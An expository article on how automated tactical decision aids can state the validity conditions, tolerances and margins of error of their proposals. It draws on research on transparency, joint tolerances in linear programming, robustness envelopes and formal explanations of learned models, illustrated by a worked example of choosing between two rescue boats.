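# Stating the reasons and margins of error of proposals in automated tactical decision support

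## What a tactical proposal assumes

Automated tactical decision support is software that recommends an action to a person who has only seconds or minutes to act, such as a pilot, ship's officer, air traffic controller, vehicle operator or member of a military staff. The software takes in sensor data and reports, estimates what is going on, and makes a *proposal*, an action that the person may accept or reject. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates military decision support systems to the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate decision trees. Developers have since moved from writing rules by hand towards training the systems on data.

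"Tactical" marks off a level of decision. For driving, the engineering body SAE, in its summary *Automated driving*, separates operational work (steering, braking) from tactical work (responding to events, deciding when to change lanes) and leaves the choice of destination to a strategic level. Tactical decisions concern particular objects and vehicles, and they come due soon. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, put rapid decisions at "several seconds to one or two minutes"; they were describing an aid that they had designed in the 1990s for officers in a US Navy ship's combat information centre. Some typical proposals:

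- In aviation, a collision-avoidance system orders a pilot to climb or descend.
- In shipping, an assistant on the bridge suggests a change of course to keep clear of traffic.
- In the control of uncrewed vehicles, an aid recommends which of two vehicles to send to a search area.
- In air defence, an aid prompts an officer to warn or jam an approaching aircraft.

Each of these proposals is good advice only under certain conditions. "Turn right now" is correct if the other ship is roughly where the radar shows it, the officer turns soon, and the other ship does not turn into the same water. Conditions like these, which must be true for a proposal to remain the right one, are called *validity conditions*.

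### Kinds of validity condition

Most obviously, a tactical proposal assumes that objects are close to their reported positions. A proposal to pass behind a vessel is valid only while the vessel is within some distance of its reported position. Beyond that distance, the same turn may cause a collision.

Proposals also expire. One panel of the Navy aid, the response manager, showed a bar for each prepared action, running from the earliest to the latest point at which the action would work, with a pointer that moved as the aircraft approached. Hutchins and colleagues drew the bars on a scale of range, so the seconds remaining depended on the aircraft's speed. If a bar ends at 12 nautical miles and the aircraft is at 20, closing at 480 knots (8 miles a minute), the officer has one minute to act. If the aircraft speeds up to 600 knots, the officer has only 48 seconds, but the bar looks the same.

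Other people's future behavior is harder to put on a scale. Another panel of the same aid, the basis for assessment, covered it in words, listing the evidence that a contact was a threat, the evidence against, and the assumptions an officer would have to make to conclude that it was one. If an aircraft has not answered radio calls, for instance, an officer who treats it as hostile may be assuming that its crew heard them.

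A proposal also depends on the age of its data, because the other conditions become less certain as the data get older. A ship at 20 knots covers about 10 metres a second, so a position report that was exact 30 seconds ago may now be 300 metres out. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) describes an experimental display that marked sources of information green, yellow or red according to their reliability, which fell with age, among other causes.

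Finally, a proposal assumes that the designers built the system for this kind of situation. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers. Its example of decision support is an aid that suggests actions, explains its reasoning and notifies the human when it lacks the data to recommend anything. Software can easily detect an empty field, but when every field is full, it is much harder to detect that the system's model of the world is wrong for the situation.

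### Margin of error, tolerance and confidence rating

People often confuse three quantities that bear on these conditions. The *margin of error* is how far the system's estimate of a position, time or other quantity may be from the true value. The *tolerance* is how far the true value can be from the estimate before the proposal is no longer valid. The *confidence rating* is the system's stated probability, given as a number or a word, that its proposal is correct.

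A better radar reduces the margin of error but doesn't change the tolerance, which is smaller in a narrower channel however good the radar is.

Satellite navigation for aircraft separates tolerance from margin of error. Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011), an entry in an online reference work on satellite navigation, calls the tolerance the alert limit, which is the largest position error allowable for the intended use. It calls the margin of error the protection level, a bound that the actual error has only a very small probability of exceeding. Accuracy figures in civil aviation usually cover 95 per cent of errors, whereas integrity requirements cover between 99.999 and 99.9999999 per cent. Nobody on board can know the actual error in flight, so the system compares the two bounds. Once the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the system counts as unavailable, even if the position is perfect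 at that moment. ESA's *Aircraft integrity* (2020) illustrates this with a circle around the aircraft that contains all the places where it might be, and a wider circle around that one. The alarm is raised when the inner circle grows to meet the outer.

A margin of error is almost useless to an operator who doesn't know the limit it must stay within. For example, a receiver with a horizontal protection level of 100 metres is usable on a basic satellite approach, where the horizontal limit is 556 metres, but not on the more precise LPV approach, where the limit is 40 metres.

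Inspectors of manufactured parts make the same comparison, between an interval of plausible true values and an interval of permissible ones. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the international body for legal metrology, also describes how to calculate a conformance probability, the chance that the true value is permissible. If the error follows a normal curve with standard deviation σ, and the reading is in the middle of a tolerance of ±T, this probability is 2Φ(T/σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 50 metres, the usual 95 per cent margin is about ±100 metres, and the conformance probability is above 99.99 per cent for a tolerance of ±200 metres and 68 per cent for a tolerance of ±50 metres.

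That calculation covers only one condition, but a confidence rating has to cover all of them. Suppose the other ship is close enough to its reported position with probability 0.95, the officer acts in time with probability 0.9, and the other ship holds its course with probability 0.7. If these are independent, the proposal is right about 60 per cent of the time. An officer shown only the position margin would think the proposal very safe, and the 60 per cent figure alone would not reveal that a change of course by the other ship is the most likely reason for it to be wrong.

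Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, make a similar distinction between inputs and output. Their participants chose between two uncrewed vehicles with advice from an aid called the Recommender. A message that fog may affect a vehicle's speed by some unknown amount is about an input, and the operator still has to work out whether it matters. The labels "somewhat confident" and "highly confident", which participants learnt to read as 60 and 90 per cent, are about the recommendation itself.

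An error in an input can also be harmless. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) used an earlier version of the task, in which the Recommender might add 10 minutes to a vehicle's journey for bad weather instead of 14. If journey time were all that mattered and the Recommender gave that vehicle a lead of 6 minutes, it would still arrive first by 2 minutes. With a lead of 3 minutes, it would arrive second. The error is 4 minutes in both cases, but the larger lead gives more tolerance. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft put harmless errors into a tenth of the trials with correct advice, so that participants could not simply reject the advice whenever they spotted a mistake.

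### Three levels of transparency

*Transparency* is how much a system shows of its aims, reasons and expected outcomes. Most experiments on it start from the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Chen and colleagues proposed at the US Army Research Laboratory. At level 1, the operator sees the system's current state, aims and proposed action. Level 2 adds its reasons, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 adds projected outcomes, with the likelihood of success and the uncertainty of the projection.

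For example, an aid might propose sending the second-nearest vehicle to a search area. The proposal is level 1. The reason for it, that the nearest vehicle lacks the right sensor, is level 2. The chosen vehicle's expected arrival time, 9 minutes give or take 2, is level 3.

The model follows a theory of situation awareness by the engineer Mica Endsley, in which people perceive the elements of a scene, comprehend them and then project their future state, with each step depending on the one before. Chen and colleagues do not require the levels of transparency to depend on each other in this way, and suggest that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome, without the reasons. Not every experiment can test this. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft compared roughly level 1 with all three levels at once, so their results cannot separate the effect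 of the reasons from that of the projections.

Validity conditions do not quite fit the model, because constraints belong to level 2 and uncertainty to level 3, but none of the three definitions mentions tolerance. The operator in the example has the information from all three levels and still cannot tell whether "give or take 2 minutes" matters. The margin matters a great deal if the vehicle must arrive within 10 minutes, but not if it has half an hour.

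The Navy designers drew a simpler distinction between command displays, which give an instruction without reasons, and status displays, which show the situation from which the instruction follows. Their response manager did both. The label on each bar named the action, and the pointer's position within the bar showed why the action would work at that moment, which comes close to displaying a tolerance directly.

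### Misuse, disuse and how to measure them

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The paper contrasts this with paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave these two failures their standard names, *misuse* for overreliance on automation and *disuse* for its neglect or underuse. They named false alarms as a common cause of disuse, often because designers ignore how rare the real event is. If an alarm detects 99 per cent of real dangers and sounds in 1 per cent of safe situations, and one situation in a thousand is dangerous, then about ten alarms in eleven are false. Later experimenters applied both terms to single decisions.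 In that narrower sense, which is the useful one here, misuse is accepting a wrong proposal and disuse is rejecting a correct one.

Counting either requires knowing which proposals were right. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026), participants found a ship's assistant easy to understand (4.1 on a scale of 5) but said they were unlikely to change their decisions because of it (a median of 2). By itself, this could reflect disuse, sound judgement, or agreement with the assistant from the start.

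Four measures describe how an operator responds to proposals. The *hit rate* is the share of correct proposals that the operator accepts, and the *correct rejection rate* is the share of wrong proposals that the operator rejects. *Sensitivity* (d′) is how well the operator tells correct proposals from wrong ones. *Bias* (c) is the operator's general tendency to accept or reject proposals, and it is negative when the operator tends to accept. If H is the hit rate and F is the share of wrong proposals accepted, then d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on the standard normal distribution.

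Imagine two operators who each receive 100 proposals, of which 75 are correct.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct proposals accepted | 66 of 75 | 72 of 75 |
| Wrong proposals rejected | 18 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Hit rate | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Correct rejection rate | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.76 | 1.80 |
| Bias (c) | −0.30 | −0.85 |
| Right decisions in total | 84 | 85 |

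A and B have nearly the same total score and are about equally good at telling correct proposals from wrong ones, but B accepts 12 wrong proposals and A accepts 7. Whether B's record is worse depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Some leaning towards acceptance is sensible when three proposals in four are correct. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the best value of c for someone with A's sensitivity is about −0.6, so A is too sceptical. If accepting a wrong proposal is three times as serious as rejecting a correct one, the best value is zero and both operators accept too readily.

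Comparing these measures across studies takes some care. Gegoff and colleagues counted a hit only if the participant also judged correctly whether the Recommender's information was accurate, which is a stricter test than usual. In a task with two options, anyone who rejects the wrong plan automatically gets the right one. Chen and colleagues allow for a case that such tasks leave out, in which the operator rightly overrides the system but then chooses another wrong action, as an officer might after rejecting a bad course change.

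### Two dangers

An operator who knows a proposal's validity conditions ought to make fewer mistakes of both kinds. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) argues that people can trust an aid to the right degree only if they can predict how it will perform in different circumstances. Operators can base such predictions on the validity conditions. But stating the conditions also carries risks.

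Operators can confuse a proposal's margin of error with its tolerance. As a margin of error, "within 200 metres" is a reason for caution because the object could be anywhere in that radius, but as a tolerance it is reassuring because the proposal still holds if the position is wrong by that much. An officer who mistakes one for the other, with seconds to decide, draws the opposite of the right conclusion.

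The other danger is that users trust a system less than it deserves. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft ran blocks of 100 trials with confidence ratings. In each block, the Recommender rated 50 of its proposals only "somewhat confident", and 30 of those were correct. A participant who took that rating as a warning and rejected all 50 would have chosen the wrong vehicle 30 times.

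## How a tolerance is worked out

A system proposes an action because that action scores better than the alternatives on the reported inputs. An input's tolerance ends where another action starts to score better. With two options and two uncertain inputs, a few lines of algebra are enough to find that point. With dozens of inputs, or with a model learnt from data, the search needs special software and sometimes takes longer than the operator has.

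### Two rescue boats

A vessel without power lies on the straight line between two rescue boats. Boat 1 is 12 km away and travels at 40 km/h, so it needs 18 minutes. Boat 2 is 20 km away and travels at 60 km/h, so it needs 20 minutes. The system proposes boat 1, which would arrive 2 minutes sooner.

Suppose the vessel is really x km nearer boat 2 than reported. Boat 1 takes 1.5 minutes per kilometre and now needs 18 + 1.5x minutes. Boat 2 takes 1 minute per kilometre and needs 20 − x. Suppose also that boat 1 leaves t minutes late, while boat 2 would have left on time. Boat 1 still arrives first if 18 + 1.5x + t < 20 − x, which simplifies to

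2.5x + t < 2.

The right-hand side is the lead in minutes, and the left-hand side is how much the errors reduce it. A kilometre of position error reduces the lead by 2.5 minutes, because boat 1 has further to go and boat 2 less far.

If boat 1 leaves on time, the position tolerance is 0.8 km. If the position is exact, boat 1 can leave up to 2 minutes late. These are *separate tolerances*, because each assumes that the other input is exact. An officer who checked a position error of 0.6 km and a late departure of 1 minute one at a time would find both within tolerance. Together, however, they delay boat 1's arrival by 2.5 minutes, and boat 2 would have arrived half a minute sooner.

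The tolerance also depends on the direction of the error. If the vessel is nearer boat 1 than reported, boat 1's lead grows. If it is off to one side of the line, both boats have further to go, and the tolerance is about 7.8 km. The 0.8 km tolerance therefore applies only in the worst direction, which makes the safe region awkward to draw (see the next section).

Suppose the position error along the line follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 km. The proposal then fails about 5.5 per cent of the time, when the vessel is more than 0.8 km closer to boat 2 than estimated. If boat 1 is a minute late, the tolerance falls to 0.4 km and the proposal fails about 21 per cent of the time. The usual 95 per cent margin of error is about ±1 km, which is wider than the 0.8 km tolerance. Even so, if boat 1 is on time, it is the right choice more than nine times in ten, because half of all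 errors are in the harmless direction and large ones are rare. A system that withheld every proposal whose margin exceeded its tolerance would withhold this one.

The tolerance also gives the proposal an expiry time. If the vessel drifts towards boat 2 at 0.02 km a minute, it uses up the 0.8 km in 40 minutes. This figure ignores any drift while the boats are under way.

### Best and good enough

So far, "right" has meant that boat 1 is the faster boat. A coordinator may care only that help arrives within 20 minutes, perhaps because the crew can keep the vessel afloat for that long. Boat 2's journey is then irrelevant, and the condition becomes 1.5x + t ≤ 2.

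| | Boat 1 arrives first | Boat 1 arrives within 20 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tolerance towards boat 2, no delay | 0.8 km | 1.33 km |
| Tolerance to the side, no delay | 7.8 km | 5.8 km |
| Tolerance for delay, exact position | 2 min | 2 min |
| Error of 0.6 km and delay of 1 min | No, second by 30 seconds | Yes, in 19.9 minutes |
| Chance of failure, no delay | 5.5% | 0.4% |
| Chance of failure, 1 min late | 21% | 9% |

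"Good enough" is the easier standard to meet along the line but the harder one to the side. At 7 km off the line, boat 1 is still the faster boat, but neither boat arrives within 20 minutes. A tolerance is therefore of little use unless the operator knows which aim it applies to.

A third figure, between the two standards, is how much is lost if the proposal is wrong. *Tolerance Sensitivity and Optimality Bounds in Linear Programming* (2004) covers what happens to a solution when the errors exceed its tolerance and it may no longer be the best. For the boats, the loss is 2.5x + t − 2 minutes whenever that is positive. In the combined case it is 30 seconds, and a coordinator who knew this might well leave boat 1 on its way.

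### Joint tolerances in linear programming

Operations researchers met the problem of combined errors decades ago in linear programming, a method for finding the best plan when the aim and all the limits are weighted sums, such as total fuel or total flying hours. Ordinary sensitivity analysis in linear programming varies one input at a time, so it produces a separate range for each, like the 0.8 km and the 2 minutes.

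*Hundred Percent Rule* (2013), an encyclopedia entry, describes a quick check for several changes at once. The check divides each change by its own range and adds up the fractions, and the solution still holds if the sum is one or less. For the boats, 0.6/0.8 + 1/2 is 1.25, so the changes fail the check. The rule is exact when there is only one condition, as here. When there are several, the solution can still hold with a sum above one, because the ranges may come from different conditions.

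A computer can do that easily, but it is too much arithmetic for an officer in a hurry. Wendell's *The Tolerance Approach to Sensitivity Analysis in Linear Programming* (1985) offered a single percentage instead, a *joint tolerance*. The same solution stays optimal as long as every chosen input is accurate to within that percentage, whatever the combination of errors.

*Tolerance analysis in linear programming* (Hladík) gives the formula for the joint tolerance of any set of linear conditions. The formula divides each condition's slack (how far the condition is from failing) by the slack that would be lost if every input were off by one unit at once, each in its harmful direction. The joint tolerance is the smallest of these ratios.

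The rescue example has one condition, with a slack of 2 minutes. The units of error are the separate tolerances, 0.8 km and 2 minutes. One unit of either error uses up 2 minutes of slack, so one unit of both does 4 minutes of damage, and the ratio of slack to damage is one half. The joint tolerance is therefore half of each separate one, 0.4 km and 1 minute. Any position error and any delay within those limits are safe together, though the boats tie if both are exactly at the limit.

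The choice of units affects the result. With 1 km and 1 minute as the units, the ratio is 2/3.5, and the joint tolerance becomes 0.57 km and 0.57 minutes. Both answers are correct, but the second allows a larger error in the position and a smaller one in the crew's time. Somebody has to decide which of the two should have the larger tolerance.

The main drawback of joint tolerances is their size. Hladík reports that a single tolerance for all inputs is usually small, and often zero in medium-sized and larger problems. If each of ten inputs could use up boat 1's lead on its own, the joint tolerance would be a tenth of each separate one, or 80 metres and 12 seconds for the two inputs here. An officer would rightly question the value of such a proposal, although all ten errors would hardly ever be at their worst together.

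One remedy is to give each input its own upper and lower limit. Hladík works through a case with two conditions and two inputs, estimated at 2 and 3. A single joint tolerance lets both inputs vary by 20 per cent either way. An older method with individual limits lets the first input rise by 50 per cent and the second fall without limit. Hladík's procedure starts from those limits, fixes each one that cannot grow, and shares the remaining slack among the others. It lets the first input rise by 140 per cent without weakening the guarantee.

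Hladík also proves that finding the largest joint tolerance within which a given solution stays optimal is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large problem. A system that must answer in seconds may have to use a smaller tolerance that it can compute in time.

These calculations treat errors as independent, but often they are not. Suppose the boats' speeds are uncertain and everything else is exact. If boat 1 may be slower than expected while boat 2 is faster, the joint tolerance is only about 5 per cent on each speed. But the most likely cause of trouble is a rough sea, which slows both. If it slows them by the same percentage, boat 1 stays ahead however rough it gets, although it misses the 20-minute limit if the reduction in speed exceeds 10 per cent. Hladík rewrites linked inputs in terms of their common causes before calculating. This works for linear links, but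 for others an approximation is generally the best one can do.

### Robustness envelopes for plans

Many proposals are plans with several steps, and an early delay can ruin a later step. *Towards Efficient Anytime Computation and Execution of Decoupled Robustness Envelopes* (Cashmore, Cimatti and colleagues, 2019) covers temporal plans, in which actions have durations and deadlines. A plan's *robustness envelope* is the set of values of the uncertain quantities, such as durations or rates of battery use, for which the plan still succeeds.

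When only harmful errors count, the envelope for the boats is the triangle of combinations below the line 2.5x + t = 2. It contains every safe combination. However, computing an exact envelope takes time that is doubly exponential in the size of the planning problem (the exponent itself grows exponentially), and the result is awkward to use because the range allowed for one quantity depends on the others.

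Cashmore and colleagues therefore look for a box inside the envelope, with a fixed range for each quantity. Their program starts from the planned values, which form a box of zero size. It widens one range by a step and uses a solver, a program for logical and arithmetic constraints, to check whether any point in the bigger box breaks the plan. If none does, the program keeps the bigger box; otherwise it undoes the step and tries another direction or, later, a smaller step.

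With steps of 0.2 km and half a minute, a run for the boats might first widen the position tolerance to 0.2 km, then the delay tolerance to half a minute, then the position tolerance to 0.4 km. Widening the delay tolerance to a full minute would bring the worst corner of the box to a tie, so the program rejects that step, halves it, and accepts 45 seconds. An operator can stop the run at any moment and use the current box, because every box the program accepts is safe. In all the test problems that the program solved, 50 steps reached over 70 per cent of the final total width.

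No single box is best, because boxes of 0.4 km by 1 minute, 0.6 km by 30 seconds and 0.2 km by 90 seconds all fit in the triangle and none contains another. The largest, 0.4 km by 1 minute, covers only half of the triangle and so leaves out half of the safe combinations. With five inputs of this kind, the largest box would cover less than 4 per cent of the envelope. Outside the box, therefore, the guarantee no longer holds, but the plan may still be good.

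Boxes were still useful in simulation. Cashmore and colleagues gave a robot 100 delivery problems with deadlines. Its preparation steps took 120 to 170 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 70 seconds. One version of the control software replanned when a duration fell outside the computed box, while others replanned when a duration was off by more than a fixed percentage.

With one uncertain duration, the version with boxes completed 92 per cent of the problems, against 79 per cent for the most generous fixed margin (60 per cent) and 44 per cent for a margin of 20 per cent. With five uncertain durations, the figures were 63, 45 and 1 per cent. It helped to notice early that an order was going to be late, since the robot could then drop it and start on one with a later deadline. The box is calculated from the deadline, while a percentage chosen in advance has no connection with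 it, and this is the best argument in these results for calculating tolerances instead of setting them by rule of thumb. The results also show the limits of the guarantee. Even with boxes, the robot failed in more than a third of the problems with five uncertain durations, as a new plan may come too late once a duration is outside the box.

### Ranges for learned models

The formula for the boats fits on one line. A model learnt from data may instead be a random forest, a collection of perhaps 100 decision trees that vote on the answer, but it is still a mathematical function that a solver can analyse.

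The basic tool is the *abductive explanation*, a set of inputs whose present values fix the output whatever values the other inputs take, and from which no input can be removed without losing this guarantee. To find one, the software lets each input vary in turn and uses the solver to check whether the output could now change. If it could not, the software drops that input from the explanation. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), the number of checks is proportional to the number of inputs, if a mathematical description of the model is available.

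An explanation of this sort is exact, but it covers only the values it states. "Boat 1, because the vessel is at this position and the boat leaves now" does not show whether the proposal would still be Boat 1 if the vessel were 100 metres from that position. In *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023) widen each value in the explanation to a range, using the solver to confirm that the output cannot change. The result, which they call an *inflated explanation*, is a set of joint tolerances.

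The worked example is a program that grades students. The final score is either the project mark or a weighted average of quiz (30 per cent), exam (60 per cent) and homework (10 per cent), whichever is higher. A score from 7 up to, but not including, 9 earns a B. One student has 5 in the quiz, 10 in the exam, 5 in the homework and 8 for the project, which gives a final score of 8 and a B. The quiz and project marks alone guarantee this grade. The project keeps the score above 7, and with 5 in the quiz even perfect exam and homework marks would give only 8.5. The inflated explanation is that any quiz mark from 0 to 6.6, with any project mark from 7 to 8.8, gives a B. The true upper limits are just under 6.67 and 9. The search moves in steps of 0.2 and stops at the last step that still guarantees a B, so its ranges may be slightly too narrow but not too wide.

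The order of widening matters even more here than it did for plans. If the software widens the boats' position range first, it takes the full 0.8 km and leaves no room for delay. That result is correct but useless to a crew that is never exactly on time. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, da Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) addresses this with two passes. The first gives each input only a fraction of the range it could have, and the second widens every range into the room that remains. With a fraction of one half, the first pass allows 0.4 km for the boats' position and then 30 seconds for the delay. The second extends the position range to 0.6 km and leaves the delay at 30 seconds.

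Rocha Filho and colleagues tried this on 12 public datasets. At best, the ranges covered 72.6 per cent more cases than one-pass ranges and took 56 per cent more computing time. The 72.6 per cent gain is small in absolute terms. It came from a small neural network that classified glass samples, where the average explanation went from covering about 1.5 of 214 cases to 2.5. On the five datasets with 13 or more inputs, the neural network's ranges covered hardly any case besides the original one with either method. Hladík's observation that joint tolerances shrink in larger problems seems to hold for learned models too.

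Another approach is to search directly for the largest box. *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2025) does this with two solvers. The first proposes the largest box not yet ruled out, starting with the whole input space. The second searches that box for a counterexample, a point where the model's output differs. If it finds one, the first solver must exclude that point from later boxes. The search ends when a box contains no counterexample. For the boats, again counting only harmful errors, it would end at 0.4 km by 1 minute. On half of the 12 datasets in the main test, the largest boxes covered on average two to ten times as much of the input space as ordinary inflated explanations. In one dataset with six inputs, coverage rose from 0.4 to 4.2 per cent.

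The obstacle to using these methods tactically is the time they take. The 2023 method took 7 seconds on average over 38 datasets, and 144 seconds on the slowest. The 2025 search averaged about 33 seconds with the fastest solver and took more than 3 minutes on the slowest dataset. In the worst case, its number of rounds grows exponentially. If boat 1 waited 33 seconds for a statement of its tolerances, it would lose more than a quarter of its lead.

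The researchers have become less optimistic about how well these methods scale. In 2023 Izza and colleagues wrote that their method could handle forests of realistic size. In 2026 Ignatiev and Marques-Silva reported that formal methods for such models often fail to keep up as the trees become deeper and more numerous, and turned to simpler models made of rules. A simpler model may be more practical for a system that has to state its tolerances within seconds, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

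An ordinary inflated explanation guarantees the output, but the decision can still be closer than an operator would expect. If the vessel is 0.79 km nearer boat 2, boat 1 is still the right choice, but its lead is only a second and a half. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) extends the guarantee to the model's confidence. For the boats, this is equivalent to requiring a lead of at least a minute, which cuts the position tolerance from 0.8 to 0.4 km.

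### Anchors, "even if" and sampling

Other methods only estimate the condition, and the simplest is to try many cases. For the boats, software draws a position error and a delay at random from their assumed distributions, recalculates both arrival times and records which boat arrives first. With no delay, boat 2 would arrive first in about 550 of 10,000 draws, giving an estimated probability of 5.5 per cent, accurate to within about half a percentage point.

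The precision depends on the number of draws and hardly at all on the number of inputs, so sampling remains practical when there are too many inputs for exact methods. It also works on any simulator, including one that nobody could write down as equations. However, it is poor at ruling out rare failures. After 300 draws without a failure, one can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

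Sampling can also show which input is most worth measuring more accurately. *A global tolerance approach to sensitivity analysis in linear programming* (Borgonovo, Buzzard and Wendell, 2018) combines tolerances with this kind of analysis. Suppose boat 1's departure time varies around the plan with a standard deviation of 30 seconds, in addition to the 0.5 km position error. The proposal then fails about 6.9 per cent of the time. Perfect punctuality would reduce this to 5.5 per cent, and halving the position error would reduce it to 0.6 per cent. The separate tolerances of 0.8 km and 2 minutes don't show that improving the position measurement helps more.

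Ribeiro and colleagues introduced *anchors* in 2018 as a way to derive a rule from samples. The software makes many altered copies of a case and looks for ranges within which the model gives the same output for at least a chosen share of the copies, often 95 per cent. Rocha Filho and colleagues give an example from a standard set of iris measurements. The anchor for one flower is that if the sepal width is at most 3.0 and the petal length is above 1.5, the species is versicolor. Many flowers of another species, virginica, also meet both conditions. The rule can be reliable only for flowers that resemble the original, but its wording doesn't include that restriction.

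The boat example shows how much an anchor can differ from a tolerance. If the copies differ only in position, with the same standard deviation of 0.5 km, the rule "boat 1, if the vessel is less than 1.28 km nearer boat 2 than reported" passes a 95 per cent test, because few copies fall between 0.8 and 1.28 km. But boat 2 is faster at every point in that gap, so an officer who followed the rule when the vessel was 1.2 km nearer boat 2 than reported would certainly send the wrong boat. The 95 per cent is an average over the rule's whole range and does not apply near the edge, where an operator needs the rule.

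*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) covers explanations that fall between an anchor and a full guarantee. They fix just enough inputs for the output to hold with at least a chosen probability. They can be shorter than fully guaranteed explanations, but the probability is again an average over cases.

*Semifactual* explanations take the form "even if", as in "Even if the vessel were 0.7 km nearer boat 2, boat 1 would arrive first." This statement is true and easy to grasp, but it covers only a single point, so it suggests a tolerance without giving one. For the boats, every smaller error in the same direction is also safe because the condition is linear. In a model with irregular boundaries, however, the output could change at 0.3 km and change back at 0.6 km. An inflated explanation rules this out because the solver has checked every point in the range.

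Semifactuals can also mislead people into adding up separate tolerances. "Even if boat 1 left 90 seconds late, it would arrive first" is true as well. An officer who hears both statements may think boat 1 would still arrive first with both problems, but together they would reduce its 2-minute lead by 3.25 minutes. It is safer to put the errors into one sentence, such as "even if the vessel were 0.4 km nearer boat 2 and boat 1 left 50 seconds late".

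### What a wrong model does

Sensitivity ranges, joint tolerances, envelopes and inflated explanations come with a guarantee, while anchors and sampling give estimates. The guarantee applies to the model and does not cover how well the model fits the sea, the aircraft or the enemy. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* calls formal explanations "model-precise", meaning that they reflect the function the model computes.

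In the drifting-vessel example, the 40-minute expiry time left out the drift while the boats are under way. If the vessel keeps moving towards boat 2 at 0.02 km a minute, boat 1 has to chase it while boat 2 meets it. The position tolerance at departure then falls from 0.8 km to about 0.42 km, and the proposal expires after 21 minutes instead of 40. Every step of the earlier algebra was correct, and a solver would have certified the result.

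Sampling from the same equations would have been just as wrong, giving a 5.5 per cent chance of failure when the correct figure with drift is about 20 per cent. Sampling also needs a distribution of errors, which may itself be wrong. If the standard deviation of the position error is really 1 km, the chance of failure is 21 per cent even without drift. The tolerance of 0.8 km does not depend on the distribution, so this mistake would not affect it.

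However, sampling can use a more realistic model, one that includes currents, waves and the other side's reactions. A designer who wants a guarantee may have to leave these out to put the problem in a form that a solver can handle. When that simplification is serious, an estimate from the more realistic model is worth more than a guarantee about the simple one.

A learned model's output can itself be wrong. The forests that Izza and colleagues tested in 2023 were right in 61 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. When the output is wrong, a guaranteed range around it means only that the model would give the same wrong output for every case in the range, so a wide tolerance can make a bad proposal look reliable.

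A model can also be wrong about which input values can occur together. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that ignoring the links between inputs can produce a very large number of redundant explanations. A solver that may combine any speed with any sea state will protect the proposal against combinations that never occur, which makes the tolerances narrower than necessary. The paper also defines explanations based on a sample of cases instead of the whole input space. These are easier to compute, but their guarantee covers only the sample.

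An opponent is the hardest thing to model. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the Swedish Defence Research Agency that proposes where to place a battalion's platoons. With 16 platoons and 14 locations, there are about 2 × 10¹⁸ possible placements. The system simulates a small selection, about 4,500 for ten platoons, and improves on the best ones as it goes.

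The system runs thousands of simulations, varying its own side's actions but not the opponent's. The enemy platoons follow fixed routes taken from a 2003 exercise, and the simulation ignores terrain and weather. The winning placement is therefore the best one found against an enemy who keeps to those routes, and the simulations don't show how robust it is to changes in the enemy's actions. To learn its tolerance, the staff would have to hold the placement fixed and rerun the battle with other routes, arrival times and strengths, noting where a different placement starts to win.

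## How a tolerance is shown in words, numbers and regions

Designers must choose how to show a calculated tolerance to an operator who may have only seconds to read it. They can use a word, a number with plus or minus, a range, a region on the map, a permitted band on a dial, or a countdown. Researchers have compared some of these formats, mostly in simulated submarines, but their displays mainly showed the margin of error, and operators had to supply the tolerance themselves.

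### The rescue boats in six formats

In the rescue example, boat 1 still arrives first if the vessel is just under 0.8 km nearer to boat 2 than reported, or if boat 1 leaves just under 2 minutes late, but not if both happen.

| Format | Example | What the coordinator still can't tell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word | "Boat 1, narrow lead" | How narrow, and whether distance or time is the problem |
| Plus or minus | "Vessel at 12 km ± 1 km" | Whether a kilometre matters |
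| Range | "Boat 1, if the vessel is within 12.8 km of it" | How likely that is, and what a late start does |
| Region on the map | A shaded area where boat 1 is faster, with the vessel near its edge | What a late start does, unless the area moves |
| Band on a dial | Needle at 12 km, permitted band ending at 12.8 km | How accurate the needle is |
| Countdown | "Leave within 2:00" | What a position error does |

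A tolerance given in words is quicker to read than one given as a number or a region, but it is also vaguer, and people disagree about what such words mean, as the next section describes.

The plus-or-minus sign suits a margin of error better than a tolerance. Operators are used to seeing it on margins, so an officer who sees a tolerance written as "±0.8 km" will probably mistake it for a margin of error. The sign is also symmetrical, while the boats' tolerance depends on the direction of the error.

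A range can have a limit on only one side. "Within 12.8 km of boat 1" is a safe condition in every direction, although stricter than necessary. For example, if the vessel is 7 km off the line, it is 13.9 km from boat 1, but boat 1 is still faster.

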